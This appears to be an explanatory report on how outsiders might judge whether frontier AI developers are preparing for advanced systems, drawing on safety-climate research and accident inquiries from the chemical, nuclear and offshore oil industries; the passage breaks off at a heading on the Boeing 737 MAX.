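# Leading indicators of whether an AI developer is on track for safe advanced systems

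## What does it mean for an AI developer to be on track?

Frontier developers are companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. They sell their current models while building stronger ones, which can pose dangers that earlier models did not. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which outside experts grade nine developers, reports that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic's Mythos system found thousands of previously unknown software flaws across nearly every major operating system and browser, and wrote working attacks for them without human guidance. A company that had prepared only for the misuse of an ordinary chatbot would have had few safeguards against such attacks.

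Regulators, investors and job applicants want to know whether a developer is preparing for systems it has not yet built. They can't see most of that preparation, but they can see indirect signs, such as a shrinking safety team, researchers who stop publishing, a rushed release or the resignation of a head of safety. Industries with longer accident records, such as chemicals and nuclear power, have spent decades trying to turn such signs into measurements called leading indicators. How useful these signs are for AI depends first on what they are meant to forecast.

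### Safe now, ready now, ready in time

Current-product safety is how safely the models already in use behave. Readiness means having the people, methods, safeguards and decision rules that more capable systems will require. A developer can do well on current-product safety with little readiness, because a weak model may be harmless even if nobody worked to make it safe.

Experts who graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute gave separate grades for current harms and for "existential safety", which covers preparedness for extreme risks from future systems. Anthropic received a B- for current harms and a D+ for preparedness. Seven of the nine companies did worse on preparedness than on current harms, and the other two, xAI and Mistral, failed both. The two grades are not directly comparable, since the current-harms grade draws heavily on benchmark scores and the preparedness grade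 on strategies, internal monitoring and published research. Still, one grade could not be inferred from the other. The Chinese developers Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud came close to OpenAI on current harms (C- against C) but got an F for preparedness, where OpenAI got a D+.

Being ready today is different from being on track to be ready when it matters. Miles Brundage drew this distinction in October 2024. He had advised OpenAI on its readiness for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the company defines as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. He left that month, as Fortune (2024) reported, and OpenAI broke up the AGI readiness team. His essay about leaving said that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier developer was ready, and that the world was not ready either. He did not think OpenAI's leaders would dispute this. He treated whether the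 company and the world were on track to be ready at the relevant time as a separate question. He gave no firm verdict on it, though he judged the remaining gaps large enough to keep him working on AI policy for the rest of his career.

Calling a developer "on track" is a forecast that it will be ready by a particular date. It may not be ready now, since nobody finishes preparing for a system years before it exists. Suppose a developer needs twenty working tests for dangerous abilities before it releases its next model. It has eight and finishes two more each month. The developer is on track if the model comes in six months, when it will have all twenty tests, but off track if the model comes in three, when it will have only fourteen. Faster research can therefore put a developer off track even if its safety staff stays the same, so headcount alone can't show whether it is on track. The forecast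 is harder for real developers because nobody can tell them how many tests they need.

Companies in heavy industry have long mistaken measures of personal safety for measures of process safety. Personal safety concerns falls, electrocutions and vehicle accidents. Process safety concerns escapes of toxic or flammable material, which can kill many people at once. Hopkins (2009), in *Thinking about process safety indicators*, pointed out that injury statistics mostly reflect personal safety, and that nobody in the airline industry would mistake an airline's rate of staff injuries for a measure of air safety. Before the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in March 2005, the site's recorded injury rate was one third of the industry average. Similarly, a chatbot's scores on today's safety benchmarks may be a poor measure of its developer's readiness for advanced systems. The parallel is imperfect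 because some safeguards carry over from one model to the next, whereas a handrail does nothing to keep a pressure vessel from failing.

### Indicators, precursors and prediction

A leading indicator is a measurement, taken before an outcome, that helps predict it. A lagging indicator, such as an accident count, measures what has already gone wrong. YHEC's *Scoping Review of Leading Indicators* (2024) makes the usual criticism that accident counts record past events and cannot show which factors contributed to safety.

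A precursor is a smaller event, such as a near miss, that shares causes with a possible major accident, meaning a rare event with severe consequences. The National Academy of Engineering's *Understanding Accident Precursors* describes it more simply as a situation with some but not all of the ingredients of something worse. In the academy's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), a committee chose a broad definition but noted that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission counts only events above a set severity. A high threshold lets dangerous events go unreported, especially those that nobody anticipated, while a low one produces more false alarms than staff can handle. The committee warned that a precise definition may be impossible for new technologies.

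The committee also distinguished events from underlying conditions, such as an organisation's culture, which can make an accident more likely without being part of any particular accident. Most of the signals outsiders watch at AI developers are conditions. For example, a shrunken safety team can make an accident more likely, whereas a jammed valve can be part of the accident itself.

Predictive validity is how well a measure forecasts a later outcome. Researchers establish it by comparing earlier measurements with later outcomes, allowing for other differences between the organisations. *Lagging or leading?* (Yorio, Haas and colleagues, 2020) tested whether injuries and near misses at 24,910 American mines between 2006 and 2017 predicted a fatal event at the same mine the following year, allowing for hours worked. Each additional near miss was associated with about 3 per cent higher odds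 of a fatal event, and each additional reportable injury with about 4 per cent higher odds. Permanently disabling injuries showed no significant association. Detecting effects of that size requires a very large sample, and the Future of Life Institute graded only nine AI developers.

### Why researchers disagree about what counts as leading

An injury count is the textbook lagging indicator, yet in the mines it had some power to predict. The relation also ran backwards. After a year with a fatal event, Yorio and colleagues found, mines reported about two-thirds more near misses. (A death may make people readier to report, so the count could be measuring candour as well as danger.)

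Hopkins had already argued that the distinction between leading and lagging indicators was muddled, after examining two influential documents. The Baker panel, which investigated safety at BP's refineries after the Texas City explosion, criticised BP for relying on lagging indicators. Yet the most important new measure it recommended was a count of fires, explosions, releases and process-related injuries, which is also a lagging indicator. In a 2006 guide from the UK's Health and Safety Executive, Hopkins found three kinds of measurement and three incompatible ways of labelling them.

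| What the indicator counts | By the guide's formal definition | By most of the guide's examples | By its contrast of inputs and outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety activity (alarm tests done on schedule) | No label | Leading | Leading |
| Failures that the activity uncovers (alarms that fail a test) | Leading | Leading | Lagging |
| Failures in use (alarms that fail in operation) | Lagging | Lagging | Lagging |

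Hopkins concluded that the label is "of little consequence". An indicator should measure how well the safety controls work, and the events it counts should happen often enough to yield a rate. Where deaths are frequent, as they were in Chinese coal mines, the death rate is the decisive test, and a rising number of safety audits is no evidence that the controls work if the deaths continue. A single refinery may go years without a death, so its managers must count something more common, such as leaks. Hopkins advises moving upstream from the accident only as far as necessary to find events frequent enough to count.

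*Constructs of leading indicators* (Bayramova, Edwards and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 93 publications and found conflicting definitions of the term. Some researchers call a near miss a leading indicator because it may predict something worse, while others call it lagging because it has already happened. The paper attributes much of the confusion to a failure to separate passive from active leading indicators. Passive indicators reflect decisions an organisation made before work began, such as a rule about protective boots, and they change slowly. Active indicators, such as the quality of the safety meeting before a job, show what is happening during the work, while there is still time to correct it. At an AI developer, the company's legal structure would be a passive indicator, and the share of planned tests that staff complete before a particular release would be an active one.

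In *Neither Leading Nor Lagging*, Mazri (2024) doubts that better sorting of indicators into leading and lagging will help. Safety researchers took the terms from economics, where a turning point is a change of trend in a series of numbers. In safety, the turning point may be an accident, the weakening of a barrier or a change in the organisation, depending on the researcher's theory of accidents. Mazri suggests that whether an indicator leads or lags depends largely on how an organisation uses it.

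For AI developers, it is sensible to treat "leading" as a claim that one signal predicts one outcome, which evidence can support or refute. In *A Systems Thinking Approach to Leading Indicators in the Petrochemical Industry*, Leveson (2013) argues that decades of searching for indicators that work across a whole industry have brought little progress, perhaps because no such indicators exist. Before an accident, warning signs look like noise. She recommends indicators specific to each system. If she is right, comparing safety headcounts across companies may be less informative than checking closely whether one company's own release tests still work.

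### Four kinds of signal, and who can see them

The signals that people cite about AI developers fall into four families: staffing, research output, decision records and the treatment of safety leaders.

Outsiders can follow staffing through departures, job advertisements, the numbers a company announces and sometimes the accounts of former employees. In August 2024, Fortune (2024) reported, based on former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo's account, that about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety at the company remained. Only insiders could know whether those 16 had the computing power and authority they needed, or whether other teams had taken over some of the work.

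Research output is easier to observe, since anyone can count and read papers. But outsiders do not see unpublished results, or whether the engineers training the next model used the published ones. A short list of papers can also reflect a strict review policy. Brundage gave OpenAI's limits on publishing as one of his reasons for leaving. A long list can mislead too, because, as Hopkins warned, managers begin to manage an indicator once it has consequences. For example, they can train more people by shortening the course, and do so in good conscience. A company could similarly raise its count of safety papers.

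A decision record documents who decided to train, release, delay or stop a system, on what evidence and under which rule. Outsiders see only the release and the published rule. The rule is usually part of a safety framework, a published policy in which a developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies with such policies, eight of which set conditions for halting development. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026 according to the National Law Review's *California Enacts SB 53* (2025), requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

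Outsiders may learn little about a developer's next decision from its published safety policy. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed twelve of these policies and found that vague commitments make it hard to predict what a company will do or to determine whether it kept its word. Companies also revise their policies, and Anthropic's had reached version 3.4 by 2026, according to METR's *Published company policies*. Outsiders don't see how a company weighs the evidence before a release or whether anyone inside objects. The Future of Life Institute could not establish which internal body at Google DeepMind, if any, can stop a release independently of the executives.

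A developer's treatment of its safety leaders includes their rank, their resources, whether executives act on their advice and what happens to them when they object. Appointments, resignations and some whistleblowing policies are public, but the advice seldom is. Brundage wrote that he had already told OpenAI's executives and board a fair amount about the gaps he saw, but outsiders cannot check what they did about it.

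All this makes a lack of disclosure hard to interpret. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it relies mainly on public information, cannot verify what companies tell it, and has difficulty telling poor disclosure from poor practice. It sent the nine companies a survey to fill the gaps, and five replied.

### How a signal could predict an outcome

Suppose that ten people build the invented developer's twenty tests. In spring, six of them leave. In autumn, the company releases its new model, and criminals use it to break into hospital networks. The departures might relate to the break-ins in three ways.

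Staff departures may cause safety problems. For example, if six of a company's ten testers leave, the remaining four finish fewer tests. If the test for hacking ability is among those left undone, nobody discovers in time what the model can do. The company would have found the problem if it had replaced the six promptly.

Or the departures and the break-ins may share a cause. Suppose management decided in winter to put release dates above everything else. The six left because nobody heeded their warnings, and under the same pressure the company dropped a safeguard that completed tests had shown to be necessary. The departures would still be a useful warning to a forecaster, but hiring six replacements would not have restored the safeguard. Leveson attributes most major accidents to a similar drift towards danger, in which managers relax controls under conflicting goals. Before the disaster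 at its Bhopal plant, Union Carbide ordered cost cuts, and maintenance, training and staffing all deteriorated.

The departures may also reflect past trouble. Suppose the company released a badly faulty model the year before, and has since replaced the managers responsible and rewritten its release rules. Six people who lost patience during that episode found other jobs and left. Their departures are a delayed result of the earlier failure and are not evidence about the autumn model. If the break-ins happen anyway, something else caused them.

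These routes can operate together. Yorio and colleagues describe earlier research on 28 offshore oil and gas installations, which measured safety climate, employees' shared perception of how highly their organisation prioritises safety. Safety climate predicted incidents over the following twelve months, and incidents over the preceding twelve months predicted safety climate. A poor score could therefore reflect past incidents as well as warn of future ones.

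Outsiders can sometimes narrow the possibilities. If the company's account of its next model omits tests that it ran on the last one, lost staff are a plausible cause. If safeguards weaken even in teams that lost nobody, management's priorities are the likelier explanation. A burst of resignations soon after a known failure, followed by careful releases, is best explained as a reaction to that failure. A regulator needs to know whether a signal causes the harm or only shares a cause with it, though a forecaster often doesn't. For example, a minimum size for safety teams would help a developer that lacks the staff to finish its tests but do little for one whose managers ignore the results.

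## Do employee surveys about safety predict accidents?

Employees often know about skipped checks, overdue repairs and ignored warnings long before outsiders do. A safety climate survey gathers some of that knowledge by asking many employees the same questions and comparing the answers across sites or teams. On the offshore installations mentioned earlier, the scores reflected past incidents and also helped predict later ones. Research on chemical plants, nuclear power stations and other workplaces shows more about how strong such predictions are, how long they hold and which accidents they cover.

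### How a survey becomes a forecast

In most safety climate surveys, employees rate a list of statements, often from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). *Leading and lagging* (Payne, Bergman and colleagues, 2010) used twelve statements from a 2007 survey at a multinational chemical manufacturer. One was "We do a good job of routine housekeeping at this site." Others concerned backlogs of work, out-of-date drawings and whether operators could shut equipment down when a safety device failed. The company's safety staff wrote most of the statements. A few came from earlier research and from the survey that the Baker panel gave BP's refinery workers after the Texas City explosion.

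Companies record incidents by site, so researchers average the survey answers by site too. They check that people at the same site mostly agree, since an average of sharply divided answers would describe nobody's experience. Then they compare each site's average with its incidents over the following months or year. Averaging makes the sample much smaller. The chemical company's survey had usable answers from 7,728 people at 62 sites, so the analysis has only 62 data points.

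Researchers usually measure the link between survey scores and incidents with a correlation, which runs from −1 to +1. A negative correlation means that sites with better scores tend to have fewer incidents. Squaring the correlation gives the "variance explained", the share of the variation in incidents that goes along with the survey scores, so a correlation of −0.3 corresponds to 9 per cent.

A score also depends on who answers. Only about half of the invited employees replied to the chemical company's survey, and the rest may have felt differently. Managers also tend to see things more favourably than their staff. In nuclear organisations, they almost always have a more positive view of safety culture, according to *I Asked 30,000 People in the Nuclear Industry About Safety Culture*. Safety culture is a broader term for an organisation's shared beliefs and values about safety, but researchers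 often measure it with the same kind of survey. An average weighted towards managers would therefore make the company look better.

### A modest link that runs both ways

*Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues, 2009) is a meta-analysis of studies from mining, healthcare, construction and other industries. The average correlation between safety climate and accidents or injuries was −0.39 across work groups and whole organisations, but only −0.14 across individual employees. One person's answers reflect temperament as well as the workplace, and averaging a group's answers removes some of that noise.

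Christian and colleagues did not separate accidents that came after a survey from accidents that came before it, so their figure of −0.39 is not a pure forecast. Beus, Payne and colleagues separated the two in *Safety Climate and Injuries* (2010). In 11 results covering 448 groups, safety climate predicted later injuries with an average correlation of −0.24. In 10 results covering 251 groups, earlier injuries predicted safety climate slightly better, at −0.29.

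A correlation of −0.24 means that a group's safety climate explains about 6 per cent of the variation in later injuries (0.24 squared is 0.058). Suppose an inspector ranks 100 sites by survey score and picks the worst 50. If scores and injury rates both follow a bell curve, about 29 of those 50 would turn out to be in the half with more injuries, compared with about 25 if the survey were useless. The survey therefore helps somewhat in deciding where to send inspectors first, but it is weak evidence about any particular site.

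Beus and colleagues concluded that injuries predict safety climate better than safety climate predicts injuries, but the evidence for that ranking is thin. Before correction for imperfect measurement, the margin of error ran from −0.37 to −0.07 for climate predicting injuries and from −0.41 to −0.10 for injuries predicting climate, so the two overlap almost entirely. *The relationship between safety climate and safety performance* (Clarke, 2006) had found the opposite order, with correlations of −0.33 for accidents after the survey and −0.22 for accidents before it. Beus and colleagues object that Clarke mixed results for individuals with results for groups. It is safer to say that both relations exist and that nobody has shown which is stronger.

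Survey scores can plausibly both predict accidents and reflect past ones. Where managers tolerate shortcuts, people take them and some get hurt. Injuries also lead colleagues to conclude that managers don't care much about safety. A poor score would therefore be more informative at a site with a clean record than soon after a well-known failure, when it may add little to what everyone already knows.

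Beus and colleagues cite a US government audit suggesting that as many as two-thirds of workplace injuries go unreported, partly because employees fear discipline. If employees at the least safe sites are also the most afraid to report injuries, incident records would make those sites look safer than they are, and the survey would seem to predict accidents less well than it does.

### Chemical plants: which answers mattered, and for how long

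Payne and colleagues compared each of their twelve statements with three kinds of incident: spills and other environmental releases, fires and explosions, and property damage. Sites where employees thought the housekeeping was good had fewer minor fires and explosions in the following year (a correlation of −0.44) and fewer moderately serious releases (−0.42). Sites where employees said that problems were promptly corrected also had fewer of both (−0.34 and −0.29). A tidy plant has fewer hazards, and the remaining ones are easier to spot. Tidiness is also easier for any worker to judge than the maintenance of a pressure vessel.

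Answers to two statements that sound more important predicted nothing. One was that operators may act at once, and shut down if necessary, when a safety device fails. The other was that site managers focus on process safety in audits and inspections. Payne and colleagues suggest that workers almost everywhere in this well-run company felt able to take corrective action, so answers would have differed too little between sites to predict anything. But in their data, answers about shutting down varied more between sites than answers about housekeeping did, which doesn't fit that explanation well. They also suggest that such statements may matter for other outcomes, such as severe accidents.

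Payne and colleagues tested twelve statements against three kinds of incident at four levels of severity, which makes 144 possible forecasts. Five were statistically significant, whereas chance alone would produce about seven at the usual 5 per cent threshold. All five run in the expected direction and involve just two statements, and the strongest would be unlikely to arise by chance. But it would be rash to design a questionnaire around housekeeping on this evidence.

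*The Shelf Life of a Safety Climate Assessment* (Bergman, Payne and colleagues, 2014) tested how quickly a survey score goes out of date. It apparently used the same 2007 survey as the 2010 paper, since both report 8,198 responses, so it does not independently confirm the earlier result. It did use different statements, eight in all, including one about whether site management is strict about safety even when work falls behind schedule. The study matched the answers of 7,467 employees at 42 sites in 12 countries with more than 14,000 incident records from the two years before the survey and the two years after it.

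The researchers divided incidents by the number of employees, because larger sites tend to have more incidents. They also adjusted for the hazards of each site's chemical processes, its region, the share of survey respondents in operations jobs and other differences. Then they counted incidents over the first month after the survey, the first two months, and so on up to two years. The table gives the share of the variation in incidents that the survey score explained beyond what those other factors explained. Minor incidents include small cuts and damage below $10,000. More serious ones include broken bones and damage of $10,000 to $150,000.

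| Period after the survey | Minor incidents | More serious incidents |
|---|---|---|
| First month | 1.8% | 10.8% |
| First 2 months | 5.2% | 4.6% |
| First 3 months | 4.3% | 5.3% |
| First 4 months | 3.4% | 1.9% |
| First 6 months | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| First 12 months | 5.8% | 0.4% |
| First 24 months | 5.4% | 0.9% |

Bergman and colleagues conclude that the survey predicts the more serious incidents for only about three months, and they recommend repeating it at least quarterly. A researcher who looked only at yearly totals, as many do, would have missed this predictive link. Similarly, the meta-analysis by Beus and colleagues found that safety climate predicted injuries less well the longer the period over which a study counted them.

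Three months is still a rough estimate from one company. The 42 sites together had about 200 of the more serious incidents in the year after the survey, or about 17 a month, so one bad month at one plant could considerably change the first figure in the table. Because there were so few sites, the researchers judged the size of each effect instead of testing its statistical significance. They acknowledge that they may have read too much into small fluctuations.

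Survey scores barely predicted near misses over any period. Employees have more choice about reporting a near miss than a broken arm, and those who trust their managers may report more near misses. A good safety climate could reduce near misses while increasing the share that employees report, and the two effects would cancel out.

The company's own incident records predicted later incidents better than the survey did. A site's count of the more serious incidents in the year before the survey had a correlation of 0.71 with its count in the year after, while the survey score had a simple correlation of 0.08 with the later count. Part of the 0.71 reflects size, since a large plant has more incidents every year. Even so, someone who already has a reliable incident record may learn little more from a survey.

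### Nuclear plants: scores against the regulator's indicators

In the summer of 2010, Morrow, Koves and Barnes surveyed staff at 63 of the 65 nuclear power sites in the United States for *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (2014). They received 2,876 usable responses, an average of 46 per site. The final questionnaire had 60 statements in nine groups, including training, management's commitment to safety and willingness to raise concerns. One statement was "At this station, nuclear safety takes priority over production goals."

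The researchers compared each site's average with eleven indicators that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and an industry body already collected. They did so for 2010, the year of the survey, and again for 2011. Asterisks in the table mark statistically significant correlations.

| Indicator | 2010 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned emergency shutdowns of the reactor | −0.37* | −0.27* |
| Safety complaints to the regulator | −0.21 | −0.36* |
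| Inspection findings traced to wider weaknesses | −0.39* | −0.20 |
| Of these, findings about human performance | −0.28* | −0.12 |
| Of these, findings about spotting and fixing problems | −0.37* | −0.27* |
| Recurring weaknesses that the site had not dealt with | −0.23 | −0.26* |
| Extra oversight by the regulator | −0.23 | −0.30* |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27* | −0.45* |
| Events caused by human error | −0.36* | −0.22 |
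| Power production lost to unplanned events | −0.11 | −0.31* |
| Staff accidents | 0.01 | −0.25 |

Better survey scores were associated with fewer problems on every indicator in 2011, which would rarely happen by chance. The links are again modest, with the survey explaining about 7 per cent of the variation in the next year's emergency shutdowns and 20 per cent of the variation in chemical impurities. Staff accidents were the only indicator without a significant link in either year, though the 2011 link was close to significant. Morrow and colleagues suggest that accident rates are less relevant to safety culture than the other measures, which fits the earlier distinction between personal safety and process safety.

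Some of the indicators overlap with the survey. Employees who distrust their plant's internal channels are likely both to rate it poorly and to complain to the regulator, so the two measures partly reflect the same discontent. The clearest example is "questioning attitude", a group of statements about whether staff promptly identify and report conditions that could affect safety. Its correlation with the next year's complaints was −0.48, the strongest forecast in the study. Emergency shutdowns and water chemistry are a fairer test, because neither depends on anyone's opinion of management.

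Morrow and colleagues did not test whether the survey improved on forecasts made from the 2010 indicators alone. A plant with many shutdowns in 2010 might have had both unhappy staff that year and more shutdowns in 2011, and a forecaster could have predicted the 2011 shutdowns from the 2010 ones without the survey. Taken together, the nine groups of statements gave a clearly significant forecast for only two of the 2011 indicators, complaints and water chemistry.

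The least useful survey statements were about respondents' own sense of responsibility, such as "It is my responsibility to raise nuclear safety concerns." The average answer was 6.54 out of 7. Nearly everyone claims to take safety seriously, so the answers do little to distinguish one plant from another.

### Do the same surveys warn of major accidents?

None of this research tested whether surveys predict major accidents. The chemical company had a further category for incidents that caused fatal, life-threatening or permanently disabling injuries or more than $150,000 in damage. These were so rare that both Payne and colleagues and Bergman and colleagues had to leave them out. The nuclear study used shutdowns and inspection findings because reactor accidents are so rare.

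A survey that predicts small incidents might still predict large ones, if small incidents lead to large ones or share their causes. But each step in such a chain weakens the prediction. Suppose safety climate has a correlation of −0.3 with small incidents, small incidents have a correlation of 0.3 with major accidents, and climate is related to major accidents only through small incidents. The correlation between climate and major accidents is then −0.3 × 0.3 = −0.09, so climate explains less than 1 per cent of the variation in major accidents.

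Safety climate may still be connected to severe accidents. Employees who fear their managers may keep quiet about a fault that could destroy the plant, even if they wear their helmets and rarely get hurt. Bergman and colleagues suggest that a momentary lapse might explain a stumble on the stairs, whereas a fall from height during maintenance might stem from the organisation's priorities. If that is right, questions about priorities could predict severe accidents better than minor injuries, but testing this would require data that include severe accidents.

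One case is the Norwegian oil and gas platform Snorre A. In 2004 its operator, Statoil, lost control of a well, causing an undersea gas blowout that nearly ended in disaster. Wackers and Coeckelbergh (2008), in *Vulnerability and imagination in the Snorre A gas blowout and recovery*, blame a culture of optimising business performance that had extended to safety-critical work. They credit the crew's imagination with saving the platform.

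Employees on the Snorre A platform answered a safety culture survey in 2003, before the blowout. In *Assessing safety culture*, Antonsen compared the results with the reports of two investigations into the blowout and found few similarities between the culture described before and after the event. The survey appears to have missed weaknesses that nearly destroyed the platform.

Another possible explanation is that conditions worsened between the survey and the blowout. The chemical company's experience suggests that a score can become outdated within months. The investigators also knew what had happened and were looking for its causes, which makes a bad culture easier to find. A fairer test would compare Snorre A's scores with those of similar platforms that had no blowout. Texas City presents the same problem. A survey also preceded the explosion there, but one accident can't show how often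 similar answers are followed by no accident.

### What a survey could reveal about an AI developer

None of these studies covered an AI company, and they don't show whether any frontier developer runs a comparable survey. A developer could run one without publishing it. The Future of Life Institute sent nine developers a questionnaire about their practices, but this is no substitute because it did not sample their employees. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has provisions on risk culture, so regulators are already considering the subject.

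Comparing whole companies would reveal little, because with nine developers a correlation must reach about 0.67 to be statistically significant, which is much larger than any survey result in the studies above. Comparing teams within one company is more promising. Detecting a correlation of −0.24 four times out of five would take about 130 teams. The comparison would also have fewer confounding factors, since the teams share the same top management and, ideally, the same definition of an incident.

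To test whether its survey has predictive value, the company would need to compare the results with events that happen often. These might include skipped release tests, safeguards found switched off, or employees gaining access to a model without permission. A survey that predicted such lapses would help managers find struggling teams, but this wouldn't show that it could also predict a catastrophe.

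The results from the chemical and nuclear plants favour statements about what employees can see over statements about their own good intentions. "My team fixes the problems that safety tests reveal before we release a model" is likely to be more useful than "I take AI safety seriously." The first resembles the statement about prompt correction, which had some success at the chemical plants, while the second resembles the one that nearly every nuclear worker endorsed.

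An annual survey would probably be too infrequent for a frontier AI developer. Bergman and colleagues expect scores to go out of date sooner in faster-paced organisations, and they warn that heavy staff turnover can make an old score obsolete. A frontier developer may release several models and reorganise its safety teams within a year.

Turnover can also raise a score when safety hasn't improved. If the six testers who left the invented developer in the previous section had each rated their company 2 out of 5, and the four who stayed had each rated it 4, the team's average would have risen from 2.8 to 4.0 when the six left, even though no one who stayed had changed their mind and the company had fewer people to do the work. Anyone reading the score needs to know how many people have left since the last survey, as well as how many answered.

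If a developer did publish results, a single favourable average for the whole company would be weak evidence. Separate results for managers, safety staff and the engineers who train the models would be more useful, because they would show whether the people closest to the risks are also the most worried. A sharp fall in one team's score on unchanged questions would be a good reason to ask what had happened. Bergman and colleagues raise the possibility that such falls predict incidents, but they could not test it because they had only one survey.

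## What warning signs were visible before major accidents?

Surveys and incident records cover too few major accidents to show what usually comes before one. Official inquiries work backwards from an accident, and investigators can obtain emails, audits and budgets that a company would not have published. They can often establish who knew what, and when. Four well-documented cases are the reactor corrosion found at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in 2002, the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, the Deepwater Horizon blowout in 2010, and the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners in 2018 and 2019.

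### Personal safety and process safety

The Baker panel (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007) explained why personal safety and process safety need different controls. A worker who might fall off a ladder is close to the hazard and has some control over it, so training and simple equipment help a lot. The same worker can do little about a tower that someone else is overfilling with fuel. Preventing that kind of accident takes many separate protections, such as a sound design, working gauges and alarms, relief valves, regular maintenance and trained operators, and several of these can fail for years without anyone getting hurt.

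The panel believed that weak management systems lie behind most accidents of both kinds. Even so, injury rates at BP's five US refineries did not predict how well they controlled the risk of fires and explosions. Engineers make the same distinction outside the chemical industry. The National Academies' *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (2012) assigns catastrophic hazards to "system safety", an approach that builds safety into the whole system.

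The usual American injury rate is the number of recordable injuries and illnesses per 200,000 hours worked, about a year's work for 100 full-time employees. BP's version also counted deaths, but gave each one the same weight as any other recordable injury. A year with few minor injuries could therefore look good even if several people had died.

### Texas City: three years of warnings

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), based on 370 interviews and more than 30,000 documents, describes an explosion at a BP refinery on 23 March 2005. Operators restarting a processing unit pumped flammable liquid into a tower for over three hours without letting any out. The gauge showed the level falling while the tower overfilled, and a separate high-level alarm failed. Liquid shot out of a vent stack, and the vapour exploded. The blast killed 15 contractors in and around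 trailers that BP had placed as close as 121 feet from the equipment, and injured another 180 people.

Managers had received warnings since 2002. The table lists five of them.

| Date | Warning | Who received it | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2002 | Study found serious concerns about a major incident, after more than 80 hydrocarbon releases in two years | Site managers and London executives | A repair plan that asked for nothing specific for the processing units |
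| March 2004 | Burst pipe caused a $30 million fire; BP's investigators found pressure to meet schedule and budget | Refinery managers | A campaign to make workers follow safety rules |
| August 2004 | Process safety manager reported that the site accounted for over 90% of BP's refining losses from process accidents that year | Plant managers | Early in 2005, a new site goal for finishing overdue process safety work |
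| January 2005 | Consultants found exceptional fear of a catastrophe among employees | Site managers, then senior BP executives in February | Site managers accepted the findings and asked for more money |
| 15 March 2005 | Safety plan warned that the refinery would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months" | Site managers | The explosion came eight days later |

The January warning came from the Telos Group, a consultancy that surveyed 1,080 employees and interviewed 112 people. Employees told the consultants that budgets and production came first, that training was inadequate and that equipment was in poor condition. They thought managers worried too much about seat belts and too little about catastrophic accidents. The consultants had never seen such intense worry among the people working closest to the equipment.

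Years of budget cuts preceded these complaints. In 1999, BP's chief executive set a target to cut cash costs by at least 25 per cent. One refinery manager thought the target unsafe and refused to meet it in full, but Texas City came close to meeting it. Its central training staff shrank from 28 people to eight. In late 2004, senior managers asked for another 25 per cent cut, and the head of the refinery got less than half of it reversed.

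BP disputed that its cuts had harmed safety. A spokesman told EHS Today, a trade magazine, that the company's investigation had not identified budget decisions as a root cause. The Baker panel could not determine whether BP had ever deliberately withheld money from safety projects, though it thought the company had not always provided enough. The Chemical Safety Board's case is stronger because it includes BP's own 2002 analysis, which linked the refinery's poor condition to a decade of falling maintenance spending.

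Meanwhile, the injury figures looked excellent. In July 2004, the refinery reported its "best ever" injury rate to a visiting executive, two months after a contractor had fallen to his death there. On 17 March 2005, the head of the refinery sent his supervisors a message summarising the consultants' findings and saying that the year's safety performance might be the best ever. There is direct evidence that this misleading indicator changed a decision. BP's head of safety for refining told investigators that executives had considered intervening further at Texas City but held back because injury rates had improved.

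### Davis-Besse: a danger that experts had considered unlikely

In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a deep cavity in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through cracked nozzles and corroded the metal. In one place, only a thin steel lining still held back the high-pressure water. The lining held, so this was a near miss.

Nine years earlier, in 1993, the nuclear industry had concluded that serious corrosion of this kind was unlikely because plant staff would notice leaking nozzles before the acid did much damage. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission agreed, according to *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation*. That conclusion depended on how well staff would inspect the reactors, and at Davis-Besse they did not notice the leaks in time.

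The discovery surprised the regulator, which had regarded the plant's operator as a good performer. *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* summarises the findings of a task force that judged the damage preventable. The task force found that the owner had not made sure safety problems got enough attention, and that the regulator had failed to use information it already had when it assessed the plant's safety. The regulator later gave the plant a "red" finding, its most serious grade, and appointed a special oversight panel, Nuclear Engineering International reported.

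This weakens some of the evidence on surveys, because Morrow and colleagues tested their nuclear survey partly against the regulator's measures of plant safety. If the regulator can overlook a corroding reactor, survey results that conflict with its measures may still be right.

### Deepwater Horizon: praise on the day of the blowout

On 20 April 2010, the crew of the Deepwater Horizon lost control of the Macondo oil well in the Gulf of Mexico. The explosion and fire killed 11 people and injured 17, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016). Officials from BP and the rig's owner, Transocean, were on board that day, partly to congratulate the crew on having no injuries that led to missed work. Insurance Journal (2012) reported that Cheryl MacKenzie, who investigated the accident for the board, saw an "eerie resemblance" to Texas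 City. The contractors there had just returned from a lunch celebrating their own injury record when the refinery exploded.

Transocean had also commissioned a review of its safety culture in November 2009 and one of its equipment in March 2010, Energy Voice reported. Urbina (2010) described the results in the New York Times article *Workers on Doomed Rig Voiced Concern About Safety*. Some workers believed that drilling took priority over planned maintenance. Parts of the blowout preventer, the set of valves meant to seal the well in an emergency, had not been fully inspected since 2000, although guidelines called for a full inspection every three to five years.

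Transocean had only weeks to act on the equipment review, but it could have learned from its own maintenance records that the inspection was already years overdue. A missed inspection means that nobody knows whether a part will work, though it doesn't prove that the part will fail. This is a more specific warning than a general complaint about priorities.

The crew also ran tests meant to reveal problems with the well and wrongly judged them a success, according to Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*. Nobody had told them about the lessons from similar near misses on other rigs.

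### Boeing 737 MAX: pressure on the people who check the aircraft

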